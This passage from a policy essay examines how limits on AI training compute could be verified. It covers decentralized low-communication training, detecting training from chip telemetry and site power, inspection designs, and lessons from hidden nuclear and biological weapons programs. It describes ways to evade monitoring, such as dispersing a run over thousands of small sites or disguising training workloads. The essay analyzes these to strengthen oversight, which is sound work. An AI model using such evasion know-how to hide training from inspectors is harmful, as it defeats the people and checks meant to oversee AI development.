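The momentum term carries over part of the change from earlier merges. With no momentum and a step size of 1, the formula gives the plain average used in local SGD. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum greatly improves the resulting model. DiLoCo's developers found that groups could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, that would reduce the data exchange from 5,000 years to about ten years.

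Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, made three more changes, which Clark describes in *Import AI 398*. The groups merge one part of the model at a time, continue training while the data travels, and round each number to 4 bits before sending it. The rounding alone would shorten the ten years to about 15 months.

With Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, groups no longer wait for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so a broken group doesn't stop the rest. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated frequent hardware failures among 1.2 million chips, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training. In real training runs, the method matched conventional training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter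 model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

The main drawback is that the copies drift apart between merges, and their average can be worse than a model trained in one place. Epoch AI cites experiments in which eight groups needed about 1.5 times as much computing as one group for the same result. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much. That estimate may be too pessimistic for large models, because Douillard, Rush and colleagues find that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow. *SPICE* (2026) presents a method in which each group exchanges fewer numbers with more of the other groups, which limits the loss of quality as groups are added.

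### The largest public runs

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, appears to be the largest public run of this kind by total computation. The FLOP figures for Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B are estimates from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text.

| Run | Parameters | Total FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
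| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 160 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s |
| Grok 4, for comparison | Not published | 5 × 10^26 | Large data center |

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could help train the model Covenant-72B without asking permission (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). About 20 participants trained it at a time (Clark, *ImportAI 449*). It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data center. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. Covenant-72B shows that low-communication training can produce a decent model. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Grok 4, from 2025, took about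 a thousand times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

Covenant-72B's training also didn't need to be spread out, since its 160 or so chips would fit in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Each participant had more than 16 H100-equivalents, so MIRI's proposed treaty would have required them all to keep their chips in monitored facilities.

Two projects have worked with models larger than Covenant-72B, but neither seems to have done a larger training run. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. By then the run had used about a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's computing. 0G says its DiLoCoX method has handled a 107-billion-parameter model, but it describes DiLoCoX as a training framework rather than a finished model.

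Pluralis-8B was small, but it is a problem for monitoring that relies on chip records. The run largely used consumer graphics cards, which a registry of AI chips might not include, and it passed 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring would begin under MIRI's proposal. Each contributor held only one part of the model, and the system was 63% as efficient as a data center with H100s.

Public training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while those for leading models have grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips this decade. A government or large company that already had the chips would not face this limit.

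Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its scores, is one of the easier kinds of training to disperse. Computers in different places can generate the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need to communicate less. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained this way with more than 800 contributing machines. As developers put more of their computing into reinforcement learning, having all their computers at one site will matter less.

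### Linking a few large sites

Large companies might also use several sites because one place may not have enough electricity. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system would need 9 GW by 2030 and suggested that companies might split training runs among several locations to get it. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has already trained models across multiple campuses. Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

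Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centers near gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Together they would have about 10 GW, enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, which is a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

These sites could exchange updates at every step, as in a single data center, so they would not need low-communication training. Each step would take about five seconds, and light travels 4,800 km through fiber in only 24 milliseconds. Sending the data in a quarter of a second would require 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and add at most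 five days to the run. It still expects companies to prefer single large campuses until they run out of power.

Monitors could find the sites in such a network about as easily as any other large data center. Even the smallest site would have 30 times the power capacity needed for satellites to detect it reliably, and workers would have to bury thousands of kilometers of fiber, usually along highways. Recognizing that the sites work together would be harder. A 10^27 FLOP run needs about 380 MW to finish in 100 days, which four linked sites of 95 MW could supply. An inspector who judged each site separately might conclude that none was large enough to finish the run in that time. Rules therefore need to count the combined capacity of linked sites, and inspectors need to know who controls the sites and how they are connected.

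If the chips are scattered over many small sites, monitors may never find most of them.

### What dispersal does to the evidence

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modeling study, concludes that training on dispersed hardware could in principle exceed the proposed limits.

The main uncertainty is whether low-communication training works at that scale. Rahman acknowledges extrapolating from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Covenant-72B was larger, but its training used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's proposed limit and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Losses that are modest with 16 copies could become severe with thousands, though better methods could keep them small.

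Epoch AI's rough figures for the loss show what an evader would gain and give up by splitting a 10^27 FLOP run across sites. The last row applies the sampling formula for chip inspections to a national list of 10 million H100s.

| | One site | 8 sites | 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s for a 100-day run | 290,000 | 435,000 | 1.7 million |
| Power per site | 380 MW | 70 MW | 0.2 MW |
| Checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing chip | About 100 | About 70 | About 16 |

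With eight sites, the evader would need 50% more chips, and satellites could still detect every site. With 10,000 sites, each would blend in with ordinary businesses, so satellite images, grid connection requests and water permits would be unlikely to reveal it. But 1.7 million chips would be missing from the records, and inspectors would need far fewer checks to notice.

The evader could use only 290,000 chips and train for 600 days instead of 100. That would give inspectors and informants 500 more days to discover the project, and better chips and methods might make the model outdated before it was finished.

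Splitting a run across many small sites also takes a lot of staff. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, 1.7 million chips would have about 35 failures an hour, spread over 10,000 addresses. Software could keep the run going, but somebody would eventually have to visit and repair the machines. People would also have to rent the buildings, install the chips and pay the bills. Rahman points out that any of these people could report the project, whereas a small team might be able to run a single secure facility.

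Finding one small site could expose others through its purchase records or staff, but it would not necessarily stop the training, because methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can let training continue after a group of chips is lost. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits to suspected sites.

### Remedies

Chip tracking is the most direct remedy because dispersed training needs more chips than the same run at one site. Rahman favors a registry combined with location checks. Older chips are a weakness here too, because low-communication training can combine different generations of hardware, so an evader could add old, unregistered chips to newer ones.

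Rahman also suggests requiring registration for any cluster with more memory or more speed than 16 H100s. Proposed thresholds usually count only how fast the chips can calculate, but a cluster also needs enough memory to hold its copy of the model, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. With a memory limit as well, evaders would have to train a smaller model or divide the model among several sites, which is less efficient. Dispersed training would still be possible, but it would require more sites and therefore more people who might talk.

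Clark imagines dispersed computers exchanging information "below the waterline of the monitoring systems", but people would still have to install and maintain them. Whistleblower programs would give those people a reason to come forward. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations of chip export rules. Rahman proposes a similar program for unauthorized training runs.

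Rahman rejects limits on internet speed, which would burden everyone, and expects monitoring of internet traffic to achieve very little. Whistleblower programs rate as highly effective against private developers but not against states, whose employees may have no safe way to contact a foreign authority. Rahman rates chip registries with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states, and short-notice inspections as moderately effective against both. These ratings are one researcher's judgment, since nobody has tried these measures against a hidden, dispersed training run.

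## Can physical evidence tell training from ordinary use?

Investigators who find a data center may still not know what its chips are doing. A large training run can make a site's power use rise and fall about once a second, and researchers have used such patterns to recognize training with high accuracy. So far they have done this beside the chip or in simulations, not from outside a real site, and new training methods and grid equipment are making the pattern fainter. Inspectors who can enter the site have better options, but most are still prototypes or designs.

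### The same chips for everything

Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, partly because AI companies sometimes keep their rental deals with cloud companies secret, as 404 Media reports.

The hardware does not distinguish training from ordinary use either. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which can run either training or inference. Experiments also take up a lot of chip time. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), development took 82% of the GPU hours for Olmo 3, an open language model, and the final runs took 18%. A company can therefore have ordinary reasons to switch a site from one use to another.

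This uncertainty matters most at the largest known sites, such as Colossus 2, where even a 10^27 FLOP training run would not change how the roof looks.

### What differs physically

In conventional training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly when it pauses. The drop for a whole site is probably smaller, since cooling and other equipment keep running. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the training run's power as falling by about 30%. At a 380 MW site, that would be a swing of roughly 100 MW about once a second.

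The power draw of servers that answer users varies more independently than that of servers training a model. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes how each server shifts between reading a prompt, writing an answer and waiting. Different servers do this at different moments, so their power fluctuations mostly cancel out. If 10,000 servers fluctuate independently, the relative fluctuation in their total power is a hundredth of a single server's.

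Training and ordinary use also differ in their daily patterns. Chatbot use peaks in working hours and falls at night and on weekends, according to *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). A training run can stay near full power for months, so *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares its hourly readings to those of a steady industrial load. But users in several time zones can flatten the daily curve, and companies can fill quiet hours with training. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a site that gives user requests priority and runs training jobs on the leftover chips. A strong daily rhythm is therefore good evidence of ordinary use, but a flat load doesn't reliably indicate training.

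The fast links between chips that training needs are another clue. Meta's data center has a back-end network that gives each chip 800 gigabits per second to communicate with other chips, and a front-end network with 200 gigabits per second for everything else. When serving users, a chip that generates 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, produces only 0.00003 gigabits per second of text. An expensive back-end network suggests that the owner at least planned to train models, although it can also help to serve very large ones.

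Storage and outside traffic offer weaker clues. A training run regularly saves its full state, which can exceed 10 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters, while a server answering users mostly reads a finished model. Training at a single site can also run with a modest outside connection. Training text of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can deliver in about 13 hours. Serving users keeps the connection busy whenever they are awake.

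### Experiments at the chip and at the meter

Nvidia's chips report power, temperature, memory use and other readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, inference, and unrelated work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labeled examples, distinguished training from everything else 98.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads when the classifier's examples did not include that kind of disguise.

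The classifier also flagged about 3% of the other runs as training. If that rate held at a site with 100,000 chips serving users, one round of checks would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Inspectors could rely on these readings only if the chips' owner could not alter them.

A sensor that belongs to the inspectors avoids that last problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it was not trained on. The best clue was a brief drop in power when the chip updates the model's weights, a step that is limited by memory speed and has no equivalent in inference. They also tested four disguises,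 which slowed training by 28 to 69%. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of them and 48 to 88% under the fourth. An additional rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor, but the program learned the pattern of the operator's declared work rather than the pattern of training, and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, so a harmless but undeclared scientific calculation would also trigger it.

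Kimpson tested one small model on one chip. A real site might run many models, and inspectors would have to record the pattern of each kind of declared work in person on several days. When Kimpson used patterns recorded over a few minutes on one day, the program wrongly flagged 29% of the same work when it ran on other days.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated readings taken much further from the chips, at a meter on a whole site's power supply. Their program searches for a pulse of about one cycle per second and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate a site with no training runs would set off about three alarms a day. When the program combined a whole day's readings, false alarms fell to roughly one site in a thousand,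 and it still detected 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% more computing for the same result.

A more basic weakness is that the program detects a pulse, whatever causes it. The researchers simulated five loads that were not real training, including a regular stream of user requests and an oscillating power controller, and their classifiers mistook each for training at least 97% of the time. They also had no measurements from a real site with many chips. They plan to collect some but did not yet have the equipment in October 2026.

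### From outside the fence

The chip readings and the cable sensor require access to the hardware. A meter for the whole site could in principle sit outside, because the power line crosses the fence. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that such a meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A billing meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would miss the pulse, but phasor measurement units, which the Southwest Power Pool already requires at large new sites, are fast enough. A government with access to data from these units could look for training at sites it already knows about.

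A foreign intelligence service would need a magnetic sensor near the power line. At a 380 MW site, a 30% swing in power would change the current in a 220-kilovolt line by about 300 amperes each second. The sensor should be able to detect this change, although none of these experiments tried it.

The largest swings can travel further. According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), reports from grid monitoring have linked AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second. Power plants can also swing against one another at similar frequencies, so an oscillation would give investigators a reason to look at an area but would not prove that anyone there was training a model. It is hard to say how small a site investigators could detect this way. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes a lack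 of real-world data on how demand fluctuates at these sites. Satellites would not help detect the oscillations, because cooling equipment responds far too slowly to show changes that last a second.

### Why the difference is fading

All four studies looked for conventional training or fine-tuning, in which a finished model gets further training on new examples. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes to generating the model's attempts at problems. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for each training step. During generation, the chips do much the same work as when they respond to users.

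Newer systems also update the model on separate machines while text generation continues, according to *ReFlow* (2026), so the chips no longer all have to pause at once. In the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the chips that generated text drew about 600 watts each, close to their peak. Those that updated the model drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent much of their time waiting for new text. If the two groups were in different buildings, the power readings from the text-generating building would look very similar to those of a busy chatbot service.

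Telling training from ordinary use is partly a problem of definition. A rule that limits the FLOP used for training has to specify whether generating text for reinforcement learning counts. If it does, inspectors need to know where the text goes, and power readings cannot show that.

Ordinary use can also resemble training. Kimpson and colleagues point out that companies sometimes run a model on a large batch of stored questions, for example to evaluate it. The chips may then work through the batch in sync and produce a pulse similar to the one training produces.

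Grid operators have good reasons to want the pulses gone. *EasyRider* reports that some data center projects have already been rejected over concerns about unstable demand, and proposes a power supply for each rack that absorbs the swings. The rack's power can then drop by 80% while the power drawn from the grid changes only gradually, over tens of seconds. Meta completely removed the pulses on a very large training cluster with software that gives the chips dummy calculations during pauses, which slowed training by less than 3%. As such systems spread, an observer will learn very little from the absence of a pulse.

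If batteries smooth a facility's power draw, inspectors could put a meter between the batteries and the chips. They could also measure the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Inspectors would need to get inside the facility to do either.

### Checks at declared sites

Even a perfect power meter puts only a loose limit on how much undeclared computing a site could do. The energy for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which the meter shows. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this range on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in their declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because other formats are faster.)

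If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and other restrictions applied, the limit fell to 5.9%. That is a big improvement, but it still allows a lot of computing at a large site. Over 100 days on 290,000 H100s, the same percentage would allow about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, more than California's threshold for a frontier model.

Inspectors therefore need evidence about the computation itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes monitors on the network links inside a data center. The operator keeps full records of the work and commits to them with cryptographic fingerprints, which would no longer match if anyone changed the records. Later, inspectors choose some records at random. The operator enters these into a secure computer, which repeats the calculations and reveals only what the two sides agreed to disclose.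 The sampling formula for chips applies here too. If 1% of the records were false, about 300 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

This design lets operators protect their models and their users' conversations, which they would be reluctant to show a rival government. But recomputing a record only confirms that the logged work took place. Inspectors also need network monitors on every link, so that no work goes unlogged, and a rule for deciding which programs count as training.

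Another option, which Scher and Thiergart examine in depth, is to limit how fast racks can exchange data. At 10 megabytes per second, which is plenty for text, a rack would take more than a day to send one full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter. Low-communication training needs fewer updates, and nobody has measured how much these limits would slow it at the scale of a leading model.

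Checks built into chips could cover more sites with fewer visits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes two approaches to verifiable confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data private while giving outsiders evidence about the program it is running. Today's chips are not good enough for this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that they offer few readings an inspector could trust, and tests whether timing and memory measurements could be used instead.

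| Check | What it could establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensor on each chip | Whether the work matches the declaration | Tested on single chips |
| Power meter for the whole site | Whether there is a training-like pulse | Simulated |
| Network monitors and recomputation | Whether sampled records are true | Published design |
| Checks built into chips | Which program ran | Early research; needs more trustworthy hardware |

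The field is small but growing. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended the first workshop devoted to verifying AI treaties. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a broader workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

All of these checks require a site's owner to admit inspectors or their equipment, so an undeclared site has no monitors and no agreed records to sample. Good checks at declared sites could still make covert training harder, because a developer who could no longer hide a training run among ordinary work would need a separate building with its own chips and electricity.

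## What does the search for hidden weapons programs teach?

Arms inspectors have a good record of checking what governments declare, but despite decades of dealing with undeclared sites, they have a poor record of finding them. Informants and stolen documents exposed most of the hidden programs described below, usually after several years, which is longer than a secret training run might take.

### Watching without permission

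The first treaties to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons, signed in 1972, had no inspections because the Soviet government feared that inspectors would be spies. Each side instead relied on its own satellites, radar and other remote sensors, known as national technical means.

Later treaties made these tools more effective. As Baker describes, the two sides agreed not to jam each other's satellites or put nets over mobile missiles, and sometimes had to open roofs so that satellites could see the missiles underneath. The 1991 START I treaty also banned both from encrypting the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, with 11 exceptions a year. An AI treaty could similarly forbid owners from covering their cooling equipment or burying their power lines. Some would do it anyway, but the concealment itself would be a violation, so nobody would have to prove what was inside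 the building.

Bans on nuclear tests rely on remote sensors. A network designed to have 300 stations monitors shock waves and samples the air for radioactive particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. A training run produces no comparable signal that distant sensors could pick up.

### Counting what governments declare

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then checks their declarations.

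The IAEA first needs to know how much missing material matters. Its "significant quantity" is roughly enough for one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs use. It also estimates the conversion time, or how long a country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

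Inspectors want to detect a theft before the conversion is complete, so they typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity. Baker reports criticisms that modern technology may allow faster enrichment than the schedule assumes, and that a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of the official quantity.

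At each visit, inspectors check a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + received − shipped − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because nobody can measure liquids, powders and scrap perfectly. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it were at least about 3.3 times the error, or 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

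AI chips are much easier to count than plutonium, but an AI treaty would still need its own significant quantity (the number of chips sufficient for a banned training run) and conversion time (how long the run would take on those chips). For a ban on training runs of 10^27 FLOP or more, these could be 290,000 H100s and 100 days. More chips would shorten the conversion time. The largest sites could finish in under a month, so inspectors who came every three months could miss the entire run.

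### Looking for what they don't declare

A country must give the IAEA preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors compare the plans with the actual building during construction and afterward. They mostly do this by eye and with simple length measurements, but some of their equipment can detect altered rooms or nearby underground spaces. Inspectors could similarly check whether a data center's cooling and transformers match its declared chips. They would need an explanation if a site had 100 MW of declared chips but enough cooling for 380 MW.

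Environmental sampling can reveal nuclear work in a room after the equipment has gone, but chips leave no similar traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories check it for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. In 2003, Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but the samples still contained enriched uranium.

Inspectors also need permission to go to places that nobody has declared. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that many countries have accepted, can give them access almost anywhere at 24 hours' notice. But at an arbitrary location, inspectors must start with environmental samples and can use other methods only if the samples don't settle the question. A country can also say it is unable to provide access and offer a neighboring location instead.

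The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, allowing any member to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the area it wants to inspect.

Those five days would do little to help someone hide a very large data center. Workers emptying a building with 290,000 H100s would have to remove about 36,000 servers, or 300 an hour, and the substation and cooling equipment would still be there. But a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 37 servers, which would fit in one truck.

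### How hidden programs came to light

In July 1983, an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because one in the interior could help direct missile defenses. Construction had begun several years earlier, but clouds and long winter nights had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

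The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. A few months later, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that a Swedish company had released a satellite photo that appeared to confirm the American accusation. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in October 1989, and workers began to take the radar down the following spring, as The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported. A satellite had found the radar before it was operating, but getting rid of it took more than six years.

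Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public much faster. In August 2002, about two years after construction began, an Iranian exile group announced that Natanz had a secret nuclear site. Private analysts then found it in commercial satellite images and identified it as an enrichment plant. Iran argued that it had not yet been obliged to declare the plant, because its agreement at the time required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's current rule closes this gap by requiring design information once a state decides to build.

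Iran built a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Western intelligence agencies had watched it for some time before the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it knew that the site had been discovered. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but was not yet operating.

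Libya bought its centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, American and British officials had the ship *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port, where they found thousands of centrifuge parts. A factory in Malaysia had made them, and the network had shipped them through Dubai. The officials knew which ship to stop because they had informants inside the network. Libya, which had already begun secret talks with Britain and the United States, gave up its program two months later.

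Iraq hid its program for much longer. From about 1982 it worked on enriching uranium while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors, and some of the secret work was in buildings next to the ones they inspected. Iraq's main method used giant electromagnets, a technology the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, so agencies looking for centrifuge parts could easily miss it. An AI chip registry that leaves out gaming cards would have a similar gap.

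The largest Iraqi plant, Tarmiya, had no security fence of its own and got its electricity through buried cables from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away, enough to power about 115,000 H100s. The program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when a defector described it and inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. The discovery persuaded governments to strengthen the IAEA, and they adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997.

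The Soviet biological weapons program is probably the closest precedent for a hidden use of ordinary facilities. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian organization that also made medicines and vaccines at some of its plants. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, but the government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned how large the program was when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. By then, tens of thousands of people had worked in it. A large workforce makes a leak more likely, but in a closed society a leak can still take 15 years.

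Syria began building a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert around 2001. Plain outer walls hid the reactor's shape, and pipes to the Euphrates River made cooling towers unnecessary. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images without knowing what it was. In 2007, Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer, and Israel bombed the reactor that September. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

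Purchase records could have raised questions earlier. Baker notes that Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Even false declarations can therefore help inspectors, who can check the details against records that somebody else holds.

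The table adds two cases. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. Syria kept some of its chemical weapons after promising in 2013 to hand them all over.

| Program | Hidden for about | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Several years | Satellite |
| Natanz | 2 years | Exile group, which credited informants |
| Fordow | 3 years | Intelligence; methods not fully public |
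| Libya's centrifuges | 6 years | Purchases, through informants |
| North Korea's plutonium | 3 years | Inspectors |
| Iraq's enrichment | 9 years | Defector |
| Soviet biological weapons | 15 years | Defector |
| Syria's reactor | 6 years | Stolen photographs |
| Syria's remaining chemical weapons | 12 years | Experts from the fallen government |

In five of the nine cases, the first evidence came from people inside the program or documents taken from them. It came from satellites, purchases and inspectors in one case each. This count is rough, since intelligence agencies don't always reveal their best sources and nobody can count programs that are still secret. But it fits Baker's finding that the IAEA seems to need tips from national intelligence agencies when it looks for undeclared sites. Satellites and inspectors were most useful for confirming a tip.

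Enforcing an AI treaty would require detecting violations faster than most of these weapons programs were detected. A large data center takes 18 to 30 months to build, so a covert project could complete a 100-day training run within about two to three years of breaking ground. Of the nine programs, only Natanz clearly came to light faster than that, though Fordow and North Korea's plutonium program were borderline.

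### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A large training run should be easier to notice than a uranium enrichment plant. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb a year takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work, and centrifuges use roughly 100 kilowatt-hours per unit. That averages less than 0.1 MW, while a 10^27 FLOP run needs about 380 MW for 100 days. Investigators found Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, so they should have a better chance of finding a building that uses thousands of times as much power. Most of this advantage disappears for a 10^24 FLOP run, which needs only 0.4 MW.

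The supply chain for advanced AI chips is also narrower than the one for centrifuges. Khan's network could have centrifuge parts made in an ordinary engineering workshop, but only a few companies can make advanced AI chips.

An undeclared enrichment plant is suspicious once found, because few countries have a peaceful reason to hide one, whereas an AI data center normally has an innocent purpose. The world has about 440 nuclear power reactors and far fewer enrichment plants, so inspectors can know every legitimate site. Nvidia alone sells around a million AI chips in a quarter, and most go to companies that use them for chatbots, video recommendations or research. Inspectors of AI data centers would face a problem like finding Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program that operated under civilian cover, among ordinary drug factories.

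AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA can use the same significant quantities for decades, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its figures as training became more efficient. Governments would have to agree to each revision or give the agency the power to decide alone.

The most important difference may be that a late discovery is less useful against a covert AI project than against a bomb program. A bomb program has to keep its material and factories somewhere, so finding them after several years still helps. A finished AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Inspectors who found the data center a month after training ended could seize the chips without getting the model back.

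In 2023, Baker was cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the main problems of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had handled. The main preparations Baker had in mind were methods of checking chips without exposing secrets and a modest first inspection system that governments could later expand. Neither secrecy nor cost need prevent inspections. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's missiles under soft covers that hid the design. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker estimates that inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same or less.

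Baker also found no known major failure in the strongest version of each type of nuclear verification. Seven countries sought nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's older system repeatedly missed secret facilities. Only Iran is known to have seriously tested the stronger system with the Additional Protocol. Inspectors detected undeclared activities at three sites there, at least some of which other governments had pointed out to them. With only one known test, the stronger system's good record is weak evidence of how well it would work against China or the United States.

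Later work has questioned the technical half of Baker's case. The 2023 paper relied mainly on mechanisms built into AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written by Baker and four colleagues two years later, warns that until researchers make substantial progress, rule-breakers could probably get around both these mechanisms and monitoring devices attached to the chips. Three of the paper's six layers of verification depend instead on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, and the cases above suggest they are the most likely to find a hidden site. However, the paper rates the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

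I would put more weight on the differences between nuclear and AI verification than Baker did in 2023. The nuclear record suggests that rivals can check each other's declared sites, but it gives much less reason to expect that they would find an undeclared site before a training run ended.

### What happens when consent ends

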